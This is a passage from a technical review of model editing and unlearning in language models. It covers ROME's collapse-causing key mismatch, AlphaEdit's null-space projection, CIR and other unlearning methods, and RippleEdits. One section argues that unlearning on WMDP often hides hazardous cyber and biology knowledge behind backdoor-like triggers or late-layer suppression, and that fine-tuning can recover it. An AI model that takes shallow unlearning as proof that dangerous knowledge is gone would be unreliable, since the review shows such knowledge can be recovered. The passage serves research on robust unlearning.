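| Llama 2 7B | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5 → 50.9 | 68.1 → 0.1 |

The edits look ordinary. One changed the creator of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM, and another reassigned a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. After the Motion edit, GPT-2 XL's perplexity had risen to 6,275, but the model still passed the usual check on unrelated facts, known as specificity. A model can therefore pass this check even when it has broken down completely.

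Yang and colleagues collected the 107 edits that had broken at least one model. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 similar ones and kept the 469 that also broke GPT-2 XL as a test set called HardEdit. After 107 normal ROME edits in a row, the perplexity of Llama 2 was 37.5, almost the same as before. After the 107 collected edits it was about 100 billion, a difference that the number of edits cannot explain.

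### A mismatch in ROME's code

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the sudden collapses to the software. ROME's formula uses one key throughout: k∗, the average over prompts with random text in front. The published code used a different key in two places. If k° is the key for the plain prompt, with nothing in front, the code computed

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk°)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk°)

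The substitution looks harmless, and for most facts it is. It goes wrong as follows.

1. In the intended formula, the denominator compares k∗ with itself, so it is always positive.
2. In the code, the denominator compares k∗ with k°. If the two keys are similar, the edit is still about the right size.
3. If the two keys point in very different directions, the denominator is close to zero. Dividing by it makes the edit enormous.

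For example, let C be the identity matrix, k∗ = (1, 0) and k° = (0.01, 1). The denominator is then 0.01. The plain prompt still produces exactly v∗, so the edit appears to have worked. But another fact whose key has an overlap of 0.05 with k∗ receives five times the full correction, when it should have received 5% of it.

The keys differ this much only for certain subjects. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier text to draw on, and its activations in these models are unlike those of any later token. Random text in front of the subject moves it out of first position, so k∗ is normal while k° is abnormal. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal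 ones. Llama 2 adds a special token at the start of every text, which protects it from this problem. Its 21 failures involve subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and nobody has explained why those subjects cause it to fail.

Gupta and colleagues tried using the averaged key everywhere (r-ROME) and using the plain key everywhere (p-ROME). Each correction prevented sudden collapse. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, 97.9% of the edited facts held with r-ROME, compared with 62.4% with the original code. However, the model passed only 59.5% of checks on neighbouring facts, compared with 80.6% when r-ROME made the same edits one at a time to fresh copies. Each check compares two answers, so guessing would pass about half. Gupta and colleagues accept that this gradual decline is a limitation of ROME and that their correction does not remove it.

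Yang and colleagues found that using the averaged key for the problematic subjects lowered the worst perplexity in GPT-2 XL from 26,085 to 71, but only 5% of those edits then worked on the plain prompt. The model still produces the abnormal key for that prompt, and that key no longer triggers the edit. All of the edits worked with random text in front of the prompt.

The collapses are therefore weak evidence about how a model stores facts about Minecraft. They also help explain why successive ROME edits can ruin a model much sooner than many small overlaps would. If 85 of 21,919 edits break GPT-J, a random series of about 180 edits has an even chance of including one. The losses that Gu and colleagues measured need another explanation, because their edits came from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset in which Yang and colleagues found no such edits.

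### Keeping edits away from preserved facts

Even with the right formula, ROME only discourages changes to other facts. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent such changes for a chosen sample of facts to preserve. The keys of these facts form the columns of a matrix K₀. An edit that adds a matrix D to W leaves the layer's output for these keys unchanged if DK₀ = 0. This holds when every row of D lies in the null space, the set of vectors at right angles to every preserved key.

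To find those directions, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily the preserved keys use it. They collect the eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix Û and form the projection

P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a key by P deletes every part of it that lies along the preserved keys. For any proposed edit Δ, the method adds ΔP to the weights, and since PK₀ = 0,

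(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Suppose the sample contains one preserved key, (1, 0), and the target key is (1, 1). A plain rank-one edit with C as the identity would apply half of the correction to the preserved fact. P keeps only the second coordinate, so the projected edit depends only on that coordinate. The target receives the full correction and the preserved fact receives none. But a third fact outside the sample, with the key (0, 1), now receives the full correction instead of half, so the projection protects the sample partly at the expense of other facts.

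The example also shows when the method must fail. If the target key is (1, 0.1), only a small part of it remains after projection. Making the full correction through that part would change the fact at (0, 1) ten times as much as the target. If the target key is (1, 0), nothing remains and no edit is possible. In general, if the target key is a weighted sum of preserved keys, any D that gives zero for each of them also gives zero for the target. AlphaEdit penalises large edits, so near this limit it tends to fall short of the intended correction rather than damage the model. The target at (1, 0.1) would receive about 1% of its correction with the penalty at its basic setting.

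Real models reach the limit immediately, since Fang and colleagues use 100,000 facts from Wikipedia for K₀, while a key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 entries. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that with so many preserved keys, typically no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the only edit in the true null space is the one that changes nothing. AlphaEdit gets around this by treating eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero, which in effect gives up protection in the directions that preserved facts use least.

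The method still prevents a good deal of damage. The table gives specificity on CounterFact after 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Model | Unedited (%) | MEMIT (%) | AlphaEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | 83.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.5 | 60.5 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit avoided between a third and three-fifths of MEMIT's loss, depending on the model. On six general language tasks, Llama 3 kept its original performance through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while rival methods had brought it close to zero by 2,000.

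The projection may not account for all of the protection. Liu and colleagues measured how far the layer's output for preserved keys moved during 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The disturbance kept growing with AlphaEdit and was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no projection. They attribute much of the protection in long runs to a separate term that penalises changes to facts edited earlier. They prove that such a term keeps the total change to the weights smaller, assuming successive edits do not cancel one another. Their method, BetaEdit, adds a penalty for disturbing the preserved keys and extends the projection to earlier edits.

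There is also a reason to think that AlphaEdit's rule is stricter than it needs to be. It holds one layer's output fixed, but a model can give the same answers after that output has shifted a little. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, work with the loss on a set of retained tasks instead. Near a minimum, a small change d in the weights raises this loss by about

½ dᵀHd

where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In many directions it is almost flat. CrispEdit removes the steep directions from the edit's gradient and trains along the flat ones, using an approximation of H that does not require the model to be exactly at a minimum. Ikram and colleagues prove that, within a layer, every edit direction AlphaEdit allows is also flat by this measure, but the reverse need not hold. A fact with no permissible edit under AlphaEdit may therefore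 still have a harmless one. The average loss of general ability was below 1% in their experiments, which included MMLU and a test of school mathematics.

### Unlearning without the common part

Unlearning has a similar problem with overlap. In an MLP layer, each update to a weight matrix is a product of two vectors, the incoming activations and the gradient coming back from the loss. If another text produces similar activations, the update changes the model's output for that text too. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) compared the updates for unlearning different facts in a small Llama model. By their measure, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

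They first tried to protect other facts by blocking changes to the weights that would have disrupted a third fact, the capital of Italy. The damage to the Spanish fact was then 33% as large as the effect on a rewording of the French one. Blocking changes to whole rows and columns of the matrix lowered this to 5%, because a shared activation affects a whole column and a shared gradient affects a whole row.

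CIR takes this further by removing shared directions before it computes the update. With m as the average activation scaled to length one, and p₁ to p_k as the directions in which activations vary most, it replaces an activation a with

a′ = a − (a·m)m

a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′·p_i)p_i

Sondej and Yang remove the averages from both the activations and the gradients, along with 24 such directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They assume that whatever many texts have in common is not specific to the fact they want to remove.

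In a simplified case, the activations are (3, 1, 0) for the French fact and (3, 0, 1) for the Spanish one, where the first number represents everything that sentences about capitals share. An update based on the full French activation affects the Spanish fact 90% as strongly as the French one. If the shared part is removed, the update is based on (0, 1, 0), so it still affects the French fact, though more weakly, and does not affect the Spanish one.

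Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions from WMDP. The unlearning loss pushed each selected MLP's output on hazardous text away from its original direction. They stopped CIR when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on other facts from the same field. They allowed the rival methods a rise of 3%, because at 0.1% none had lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. After the fine-tuning, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times the best rival's in biology and 30 times in computer security.

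Those ratios need some care because dividing by a very small number produces a large ratio. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so the best rival's lasting effect in biology must have been below 1.25 points. The claim that CIR does 30 times less damage only restates the two stopping rules. It is fairer to compare the methods at the same limit of 0.1%, where the rivals achieved almost nothing. At that limit, CIR held accuracy after the attack to 51% in biology and 41% in computer security, even without retain data.

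The choice of texts also mattered. The forget set consisted of three short sentences for each question, which GPT-4.1 wrote under instructions to leave out anything unnecessary. Sondej and Yang report that this greatly reduced the disruption, as one would expect if part of the damage comes from harmless material in the forget texts. But they measured disruption on general Wikipedia text, so the model could have lost much more ordinary biology than the 0.1% rise suggests.

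### Repairing the neighbours afterwards

In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured adjacent knowledge directly. They used classifiers, which label images or short texts, rather than models that generate language. They split the retained examples into an adjacent set, closely related to what the model should forget, and a remote set containing the rest.

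Their method has two phases. The first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote set at its original level. It ignores the adjacent set, because trying to preserve those examples at the same time would produce conflicting gradients. The adjacent examples usually suffer, and the second phase retrains the model on them. Before each step, it removes the parts of their gradient that would change the loss on the forget or remote sets. If g is the gradient for the adjacent set and V is the space containing the gradients of the two losses to hold steady, the step follows

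g − Proj_V(g)

For instance, if g is (3, 4) and the only loss that must hold steady has a gradient along (1, 0), the step uses (0, 4). If g lay entirely along (1, 0), the step would be zero and no repair would be possible. Null-space editing has the same limit.

Holding the average loss steady does not keep every example forgotten. Suppose two forgotten images each have a loss of 4. If one loss falls to 0.1 and the other rises to 7.9, the average is unchanged, but the model recognises the first image again. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the spread of losses. They sort the losses before and after, pair them in order, and take the root mean square of the differences. This is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is 3.9 in this example.

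| What the model should forget | Accuracy on forget set (%) | Accuracy on adjacent set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aquarium fish, among other fish | 90.0 → 2.3 | 80.0 → 78.2 |
| Dogs, among other mammals | 89.4 → 3.1 | 95.0 → 91.3 |
| Mislabelled toxic sentences about LGBTQ people | 78.1 → 14.3 | 95.5 → 85.9 |
| One subgroup of faces | 81.4 → 25.5 | 89.9 → 75.1 |

These scores are for test examples outside the training data. For the aquarium fish, the best of the other methods that also brought the forget score below 10% left adjacent accuracy at 54.8%, so the two-phase method prevented most of the damage. On the harder face task, where the forget and adjacent groups differed only in age and glasses, the model lost 15 points on the adjacent group and still recognised a quarter of the forgotten one.

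One comparison in the fish experiment suggests that some of the entanglement is real. Without the penalty on the spread of losses, adjacent accuracy rose to 87%, higher than before unlearning, but accuracy on the forgotten aquarium fish also rose by more than ten points. Some of what the model regained about other fish evidently helped it recognise the aquarium fish again.

### Does precision presuppose sharing?

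Someone who thinks damage is a sign of shared machinery can accept all of these results, because the tools work by locating shared directions and avoiding them. On this view, the tools' success is evidence of sharing. If every fact already had its own directions, AlphaEdit's projection would leave the target key unchanged, and CIR would have nothing to remove.

That is right, but the French and Spanish facts overlap only partly. CIR works because something specific to each fact remains after the common part is removed. If the facts shared everything, nothing would be left to unlearn. The example of virus engineering and vaccine storage was based on the assumption that removing a concept means removing its building blocks. These results suggest that a method can sometimes disable the concept and leave the building blocks in place, so sharing alone does not make damage unavoidable.

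The overlap between facts may also have little to do with their content. Sondej and Yang compared other sentences with an English sentence about France's capital. The overlap was 84% for an English sentence about Spain's capital, but for the same French fact it was 54% in German, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. By this measure, overlap followed wording more than meaning, so a tool that avoids it is not necessarily separating two pieces of knowledge about geography.

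The two-phase method raises a different difficulty because its second phase trains the model on adjacent examples, which can create a distinction that was not there before. A network that ends up recognising every fish except aquarium fish may have learned to separate them during the repair. Low damage at the end shows that a network of that size can separate them, but not how entangled the original representations were.

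### The damage that remains

The damage from the best available tool is an upper limit on the unavoidable damage, since a later tool may do better. For general abilities, that limit has fallen quickly. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that AlphaEdit preserves general abilities through about 3,000 edits, but found serious losses beyond 5,000. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score had dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also became worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that only sound unsafe.

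The exact point of failure is uncertain. At 5,000 edits, all four models in the study had fallen to chance on the edited facts, yet GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether the model had really recovered or the evaluation was at fault. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) puts the failure of AlphaEdit and similar methods earlier, within about 4,000 edits. Its method, NAS, avoided collapse through all 20,877 edits tested, although the model became noticeably worse at recognising paraphrases. Liu and colleagues likewise report that BetaEdit still works after 10,000 edits, when most competing methods have ruined the model.

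Neighbouring facts have proved harder to protect, and the results differ greatly between models. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, 2,000 AlphaEdit edits lowered specificity from 84.0% to 80.0% in Qwen2.5 3B, but from 87.1% to 66.5% in Llama 3.2 3B. The drop was five times as large in Llama, although the two models are about the same size and nearly all the edits succeeded in both. Llama may store its facts in a more entangled way, or AlphaEdit may suit Qwen better. The second explanation is plausible because in Gemma 2 2B, fewer than half of the edits worked and specificity still fell by 31 points. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this happened because Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which AlphaEdit's formula does not take into account.

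## The case that unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it

Unlike the first two readings, which assume that unlearning removes knowledge from a model, a third holds that it may leave the knowledge in the weights and add something that blocks access to it. If so, the side effects would show how far the block reaches but reveal little about how the model stores knowledge. For example, a block that responds to any text about computers would also impair ordinary computer knowledge, even if the model stored it entirely apart from dangerous knowledge.

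Test scores alone cannot show whether unlearning removed knowledge or hid it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it processes text and leaves its weights unchanged. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-cyber, the computer-security part of the WMDP test, from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than one percentage point. Everything the model had known was still in its weights, yet RMU, which does change weights, had produced a very similar result with the same model.

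### Correct answers that the usual test misses

The most direct evidence for hiding comes from the second part of the neuron study by Shone and Dunlap. They compared the neurons of publicly available models unlearned on WMDP-cyber with those of the original models, to find out how each method lowered accuracy and whether the facts remained. The study covered 23 unlearned models and used the 1,987 questions of WMDP-cyber, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press.

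To pass the usual multiple-choice test, a model has to recognise the right answer and connect it to the right letter, and unlearning could disrupt either step. Shone and Dunlap therefore also removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

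The ranking test can overstate what a model knows, because the correct answer may be the most natural-sounding of the four. Suppose wording alone would put it first 40% of the time. A model that ranked it first 60% of the time would then need to know only a third of the answers, since (60 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 1/3. That would still be far more knowledge than a letter score of 25% suggests. A low ranking score doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed either, because a strong enough block could also disturb the ranking.

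Other studies, including one by Deeb and Roger and *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), also found that supposedly forgotten knowledge could often be recovered.

### Triggers that disrupt the model

Shone and Dunlap found two main kinds of hiding. One resembles a backdoor, which is a response that training has tied to a particular kind of input. Text about computer security triggers a disturbance that disrupts the model's later computation, but the model works normally on other text. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test appear to work this way.

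RMU's training objective would encourage this kind of response, since it pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* attributes part of the method's effect to such noise in the residual stream, and part to a deeper mechanism that also blocks access to knowledge.

A trigger would do the most collateral damage to adjacent knowledge, because harmless questions about computer security look most like the hazardous ones. It would do less damage to answers about computing in general, and hardly any to answers about poetry. Shared machinery would produce the same pattern, so plotting damage against distance from the target cannot show which explanation is correct.

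Rewording questions can help distinguish a trigger from a lost concept. If a trigger is responsible, the model should again be able to answer a harmless question once it is reworded without the triggering terms, whereas rewording should not help if the model has lost a concept it needs for the answer. Adding a security term to an unrelated question should make the model's answer worse only if there is a trigger.

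Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found trouble of this second kind. A single token from the forget set, included in an otherwise harmless question with no intention of attacking the model, could make an unlearned model misbehave. They conclude that unlearning methods "hide rather than erase" their target. Their explanation treats the token as a source of random noise in the model's activations. If the noise has variance η in every direction, and the matrix J describes how strongly the output responds to small changes in those activations, the resulting change in the output has covariance

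ηJᵀJ

In one dimension, noise with a variance of 0.04 has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the output moves three units for each unit of change in the activation, this noise will typically move it by 0.6. The harm therefore depends on both the model's sensitivity and the size of the noise.

Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds a little noise to the activations on retain texts during unlearning, so that the model learns to tolerate it. Dang and colleagues report that this made the models much more robust to stray forget-set tokens without weakening the forgetting or the performance on retained material. The forgetting therefore did not require that part of the damage. We would also expect this result if the original tools were imprecise, so it is stronger evidence against shared machinery than for hiding.

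*SHRED* (2026) provides another clue by comparing the WMDP-cyber questions with the texts that unlearning methods use as the forget set. It estimates that a model could learn at most 46.1% of the answers from those texts. The true share is probably much lower, because the estimate counts any shared keyword as a match, even "special". Only one of the first five matches that the researchers inspected involved the same knowledge.

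Suppose Zephyr's initial accuracy of 43.1% was the same on both groups of questions, and unlearning removed only what the forget texts could teach. It would then guess on 46.1% of the questions and do as well as before on the rest:

0.461 × 25 + 0.539 × 43.1 ≈ 34.8%

A score near 25% means that the method also affected knowledge that was not in the texts it used. Either a trigger that responds to the whole subject or the loss of a concept that the whole subject depends on would have this effect, but the second explanation fits poorly with the models that still rank the right answers first.

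Some of the knowledge affected in this way is harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 questions checked from the same test did not concern dangerous knowledge. One was about which command changes a file's permissions. The study's model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If it had kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would have scored about 30%. If it had answered all 20 correctly, it would have scored about 37%. A target of 25% on this test therefore requires the model to get some harmless questions wrong too, and a trigger that covers the whole subject is an easy way to reach that score.

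### Suppression near the output

In the other kind of hiding, the model appears to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it in later layers. Shone and Dunlap found this with four methods: gradient ascent (which raises the loss on the forget set), its variants NPO and SimNPO, and TAR, which is meant to keep models from relearning what they lost. According to 新智元, training had amplified neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Most of these methods made these neurons 3 to 50 times as active, and TAR made some of them hundreds of times as active.

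The collateral damage should then follow a different pattern. Neurons that are active on all text can affect all text, so the model might lose fluency or accuracy on subjects unrelated to security. The retain set would limit the loss only on the kinds of text it contains. If the suppression also targets particular words, such as "worm" or "port", the model might become less likely to use them in answers about gardens or ships as well as hacking. Someone who used this damage to measure knowledge entanglement would wrongly conclude that the model stores its knowledge of gardening and computer viruses together.

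The two accounts of these methods do not fully agree. Dang and colleagues apply their trigger theory to NPO and SimNPO as well as RMU. They argue that raising the loss on forget texts has much the same effect as adding noise to those texts' representations, assuming that the noise is small and the loss curves upward in every direction. Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons suggests a more specific mechanism for the models they examined. The same method could also produce some of both effects, depending on its settings and the model.

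### Do well-connected facts survive?

If unlearning only blocks access to a fact, facts that were easier to recall beforehand may remain easier to recall afterwards. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2026) tested this on four older models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, using questions about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010.

For each subject, they built a network of names, joining two names if they appeared together in the source texts, which were the seven novels and the senators' Wikipedia articles. They then gave each prompt an entanglement score:

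score = Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

The sum covers every name n in the prompt. Here freq(n) is the number of times the prompt mentions n, and hops(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest central figure. For example, a prompt that mentions one central figure and one character two links away, once each, scores 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72.

Shah and colleagues compared two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter*, trains a model to continue the forget texts with generic content. GA+KL combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The table shows the correlation between a prompt's score and how often the models answered it correctly.

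| Stage | Correlation with recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The sign changed in all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues infer that WHP suppresses the answers but leaves the pathways to them intact. They suggest that well-connected facts share more weights with other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly. After GA+KL, high-scoring prompts were also more likely to produce invented answers.

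However, the correlations after unlearning are weak. Even the largest (+0.33) explains only about 11% of the variation in recall. The score also comes from the source texts and the wording of a prompt, not from the model's weights. A well-connected name is likely to appear often in the forget set, so gradient ascent may train against it more. That would reverse the correlation even if every fact were stored in its own weights.

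Shah and colleagues tested for causation by rewriting prompts to raise or lower their scores without changing the question. Raising low scores increased recall from 11% to 69% after WHP but reduced it from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. Lowering high scores reduced recall from 74% to 12% after WHP but increased it from 37% to 62% after GA+KL. They consider this their central evidence that unlearning acts on the structure of knowledge. But the rewriting also changed which names appeared in the prompts, and an extra name can be a hint. The experiment shows that wording affects recall, but it is only indirect evidence about how the model stores the fact.

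The GA+KL figures also conflict with the negative correlation they should explain. Before the rewriting, the models recalled 37% of the answers to high-scoring prompts and only 13% of those to low-scoring ones. Prompts that appealed to authority, for example by claiming to come from a Hogwarts official, had the highest average scores and produced more correct answers than the plain versions in every GA+KL model. Shah and colleagues found the negative correlation within each style of prompt, so the relation seems to depend on which prompts one compares.

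They also trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a prompt correctly. It reached an AUC of 0.834, meaning that it would score a random correctly answered prompt above a random incorrectly answered one about 83% of the time. Besides connectedness, the classifier used the unlearning method, the model size, and the prompt's subject and style, and a third of its data came from models that had not undergone unlearning. The AUC therefore does not show how well connectedness alone predicts correct answers, but connectedness was still one of the classifier's most useful inputs.

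Shone and Dunlap found that models trained with gradient ascent suppressed answers near the output, which casts doubt on Shah and colleagues' view that GA+KL is closer to genuine erasure than WHP. The two studies used different models and texts, so their findings do not directly conflict. But the correlation could also turn negative if suppression were strongest for frequently mentioned names, so the change of sign does not show that any knowledge was removed from the weights.

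### When low damage is a warning sign

Work on distillation suggests that the best unlearning method may not be the one that does the least harm, and that damage may have causes other than clumsy tools and the reach of a block. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In one experiment, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used a teacher that had never seen the forget material and trained two students to match it. One student started from random weights, and the other from the weights of a model that had learned everything, including the forget material.

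Both students came to behave almost exactly like the teacher. By the usual definition, the second student had unlearned perfectly, with no collateral damage beyond what the teacher lacked. Yet it relearned the missing material quickly, while the teacher and the first student learned it slowly. The second student had evidently kept structures from its earlier training that did not show in its outputs.

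The paper's own method, UNDO, therefore damages a model on purpose. It first trains the model to suppress the unwanted knowledge, then corrupts its weights, and finally uses distillation to restore the wanted abilities from the suppressed version. With w for the suppressed weights and N for random values of the kind used to start training, the corrupted weights are

w′ = (1 − α)w + αβN

A typical setting is α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, which shrinks every weight to 40% of its value and adds a little noise. Changing α, which controls how much the weights shrink, affected how well the forgetting lasted more than changing the scale of the noise did.

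These results suggest that lasting removal requires substantial damage to the weights at some point in the process. Damage alone doesn't guarantee removal, because a badly broken model may still contain the knowledge. Distillation can repair most of the harm to the model's performance, although it takes much more compute than ordinary unlearning. If a method changes the weights only slightly, has no repair stage and causes almost no side effects, it may have left the knowledge in place.

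The way models store facts gives one reason to expect this. For 15 of the 18 facts that Shone and Dunlap tested, making the model lose the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. The unlearned models had about 460,000 neurons each. If facts shared no neurons, about 10,500 facts at 44 neurons each would use up all of them. A large model stores many more facts than that, so deleting a whole subject neuron by neuron would almost certainly affect other subjects.

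There is also evidence on the other side. Sondej and Yang maintain that CIR removes knowledge robustly without disrupting general performance, but after further training the model still scored well above guessing in both biology and computer security, so much of the knowledge had probably remained or come back. CIR may do little damage partly because it removes the knowledge incompletely. In one of UNDO's tests, several other methods achieved a similar balance between lasting forgetting and retained performance.

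This makes it hard to compare unlearning methods by their side effects. Suppose two methods both lower a model's WMDP score to 26%, and MMLU accuracy falls by one point with the first and by six with the second. The smaller drop doesn't show that the first method is more precise, because it may have only hidden the knowledge, while the second may have removed half of it. The reverse is also possible, since suppressing answers with neurons that are active on all text can do a lot of damage without removing any knowledge. A fair comparison would match the methods by how much knowledge they remove, but neither a test score nor a rise in loss measures that. Applying one method to several models, as Wybitul and colleagues do, avoids comparing different ways of suppressing knowledge, although the method could still hide more in one model than in another.

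## Do edits spread along logical connections?

An edit should sometimes change facts beyond its target. If an edit makes a model output that Rome is in France, the model should also output that the Colosseum is in France. This second fact is an implied fact, because it must change to stay consistent with the edit. One edit would be enough if both answers depended on the same part of the model, but separately stored facts would need two. How an edit spreads is therefore evidence about knowledge entanglement, just as collateral damage is.

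### What each outcome would mean

After an edit, a fact logically linked to the edited one may change or stay the same, and so may an unlinked fact. Each of these four outcomes has more than one possible explanation.

| | The second fact changes | The second fact stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Logically linked | The facts share a mechanism, the model infers one from the other, or it just repeats the new answer | The model stores the facts separately, or the edit never reached the stored fact |
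| Not linked | The facts share a mechanism for reasons other than logic, or the edit is too strong or too broad | The model stores the facts separately, the edit is weak, or the test is too coarse |

Even a correct change in an implied fact doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because the model may not store the implied fact at all. It could recall that the Colosseum is in Rome, recall which country Rome is in, and combine the two. Its answers about the city and the country would then both depend on one stored fact, which is a kind of sharing but not an overlap between two stored facts. The edit might also have made the model more likely to say "France" about anything Roman, which would happen to be the right answer for the Colosseum after the edit.

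If a model still places the Colosseum in Italy after an edit that moves Rome to France, it may have memorised the Colosseum's location separately, since many texts state it. The edit may also have left the stored fact about Rome unchanged. ROME edits take effect when the model processes the subject's name, so they could make it say "France" after "Rome" while the old fact remains retrievable in other ways. Or the model may be unable to draw the inference, which researchers can test by stating the new fact in the prompt and asking the same question.

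If an edit changed the facts it implies but not logically unrelated facts with similar wording, that would suggest that the model stores facts according to their logical connections. If both kinds changed about equally often, something else would have to determine where edits spread.

### RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test that covers both kinds of fact. It has 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 on randomly chosen facts and 1,000 on popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 questions for each edit. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and cover 54 relations, such as "sibling" and "capital". The questions test six criteria, which the table shows for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

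| Criterion | Question | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince becomes an answer |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession becomes an answer |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe becomes an answer, since Prince founded the label |
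| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe becomes an answer |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson remains an answer |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The answer stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA 7B and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, though they didn't run every method on every model. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model had known the relevant facts before the edit. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% and was higher in larger models. The next table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of edits.

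| Method | Logical generalization (%) | Compositionality I (%) | Compositionality II (%) | Relation specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

The models usually failed to update implied facts correctly, and they usually lost other facts about the same subject. We would expect much of this from ROME's formula. "The mother of Prince is" contains the edited name, so it produces a key similar to the one the edit targets and receives most of the correction. "The sibling of Nicholas Carminowe is" produces the key for a different name and receives little. The edit would therefore affect the fact about Prince's mother and miss the one about Carminowe's sibling even if the model stored these facts separately.

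Aliases were the exception, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. This could be because both names lead to the same stored information, which would be good evidence of sharing. It could also be because an alias such as "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the edited name, which may be enough to trigger the edit.

Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models. The model kept its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or a non-answer such as "unknown". So in most failures, the edit had some effect. The true share of unaffected facts may be somewhat higher, because the sample may have included facts that should stay the same, and keeping the old answer would have counted as a success for those.

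Stating the new fact before each question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. For edits to popular subjects, LLaMA scored 57.2% on logical generalization with the prompt and 22.0% with ROME. On relation specificity, it scored 78.0% with the prompt and 20.6% with ROME. So LLaMA could draw many of the inferences it failed to draw after a weight edit. This doesn't show where the implied facts are stored, because a statement in the prompt can override a memorised answer as well as supply a missing premise.

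### Inference or repetition?

Even the successes in RippleEdits may overstate how far edits spread. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) looked at 2,959 RippleEdits questions whose answers an edit should affect. In 1,373 of them, the right answer appeared word for word in the edit, so a model could answer correctly by repeating it. They then scored a one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model on both these questions and the rest.

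| Method | Answer in the edit (%) | Answer not in the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Further training of all weights on the new fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| New fact stated in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |
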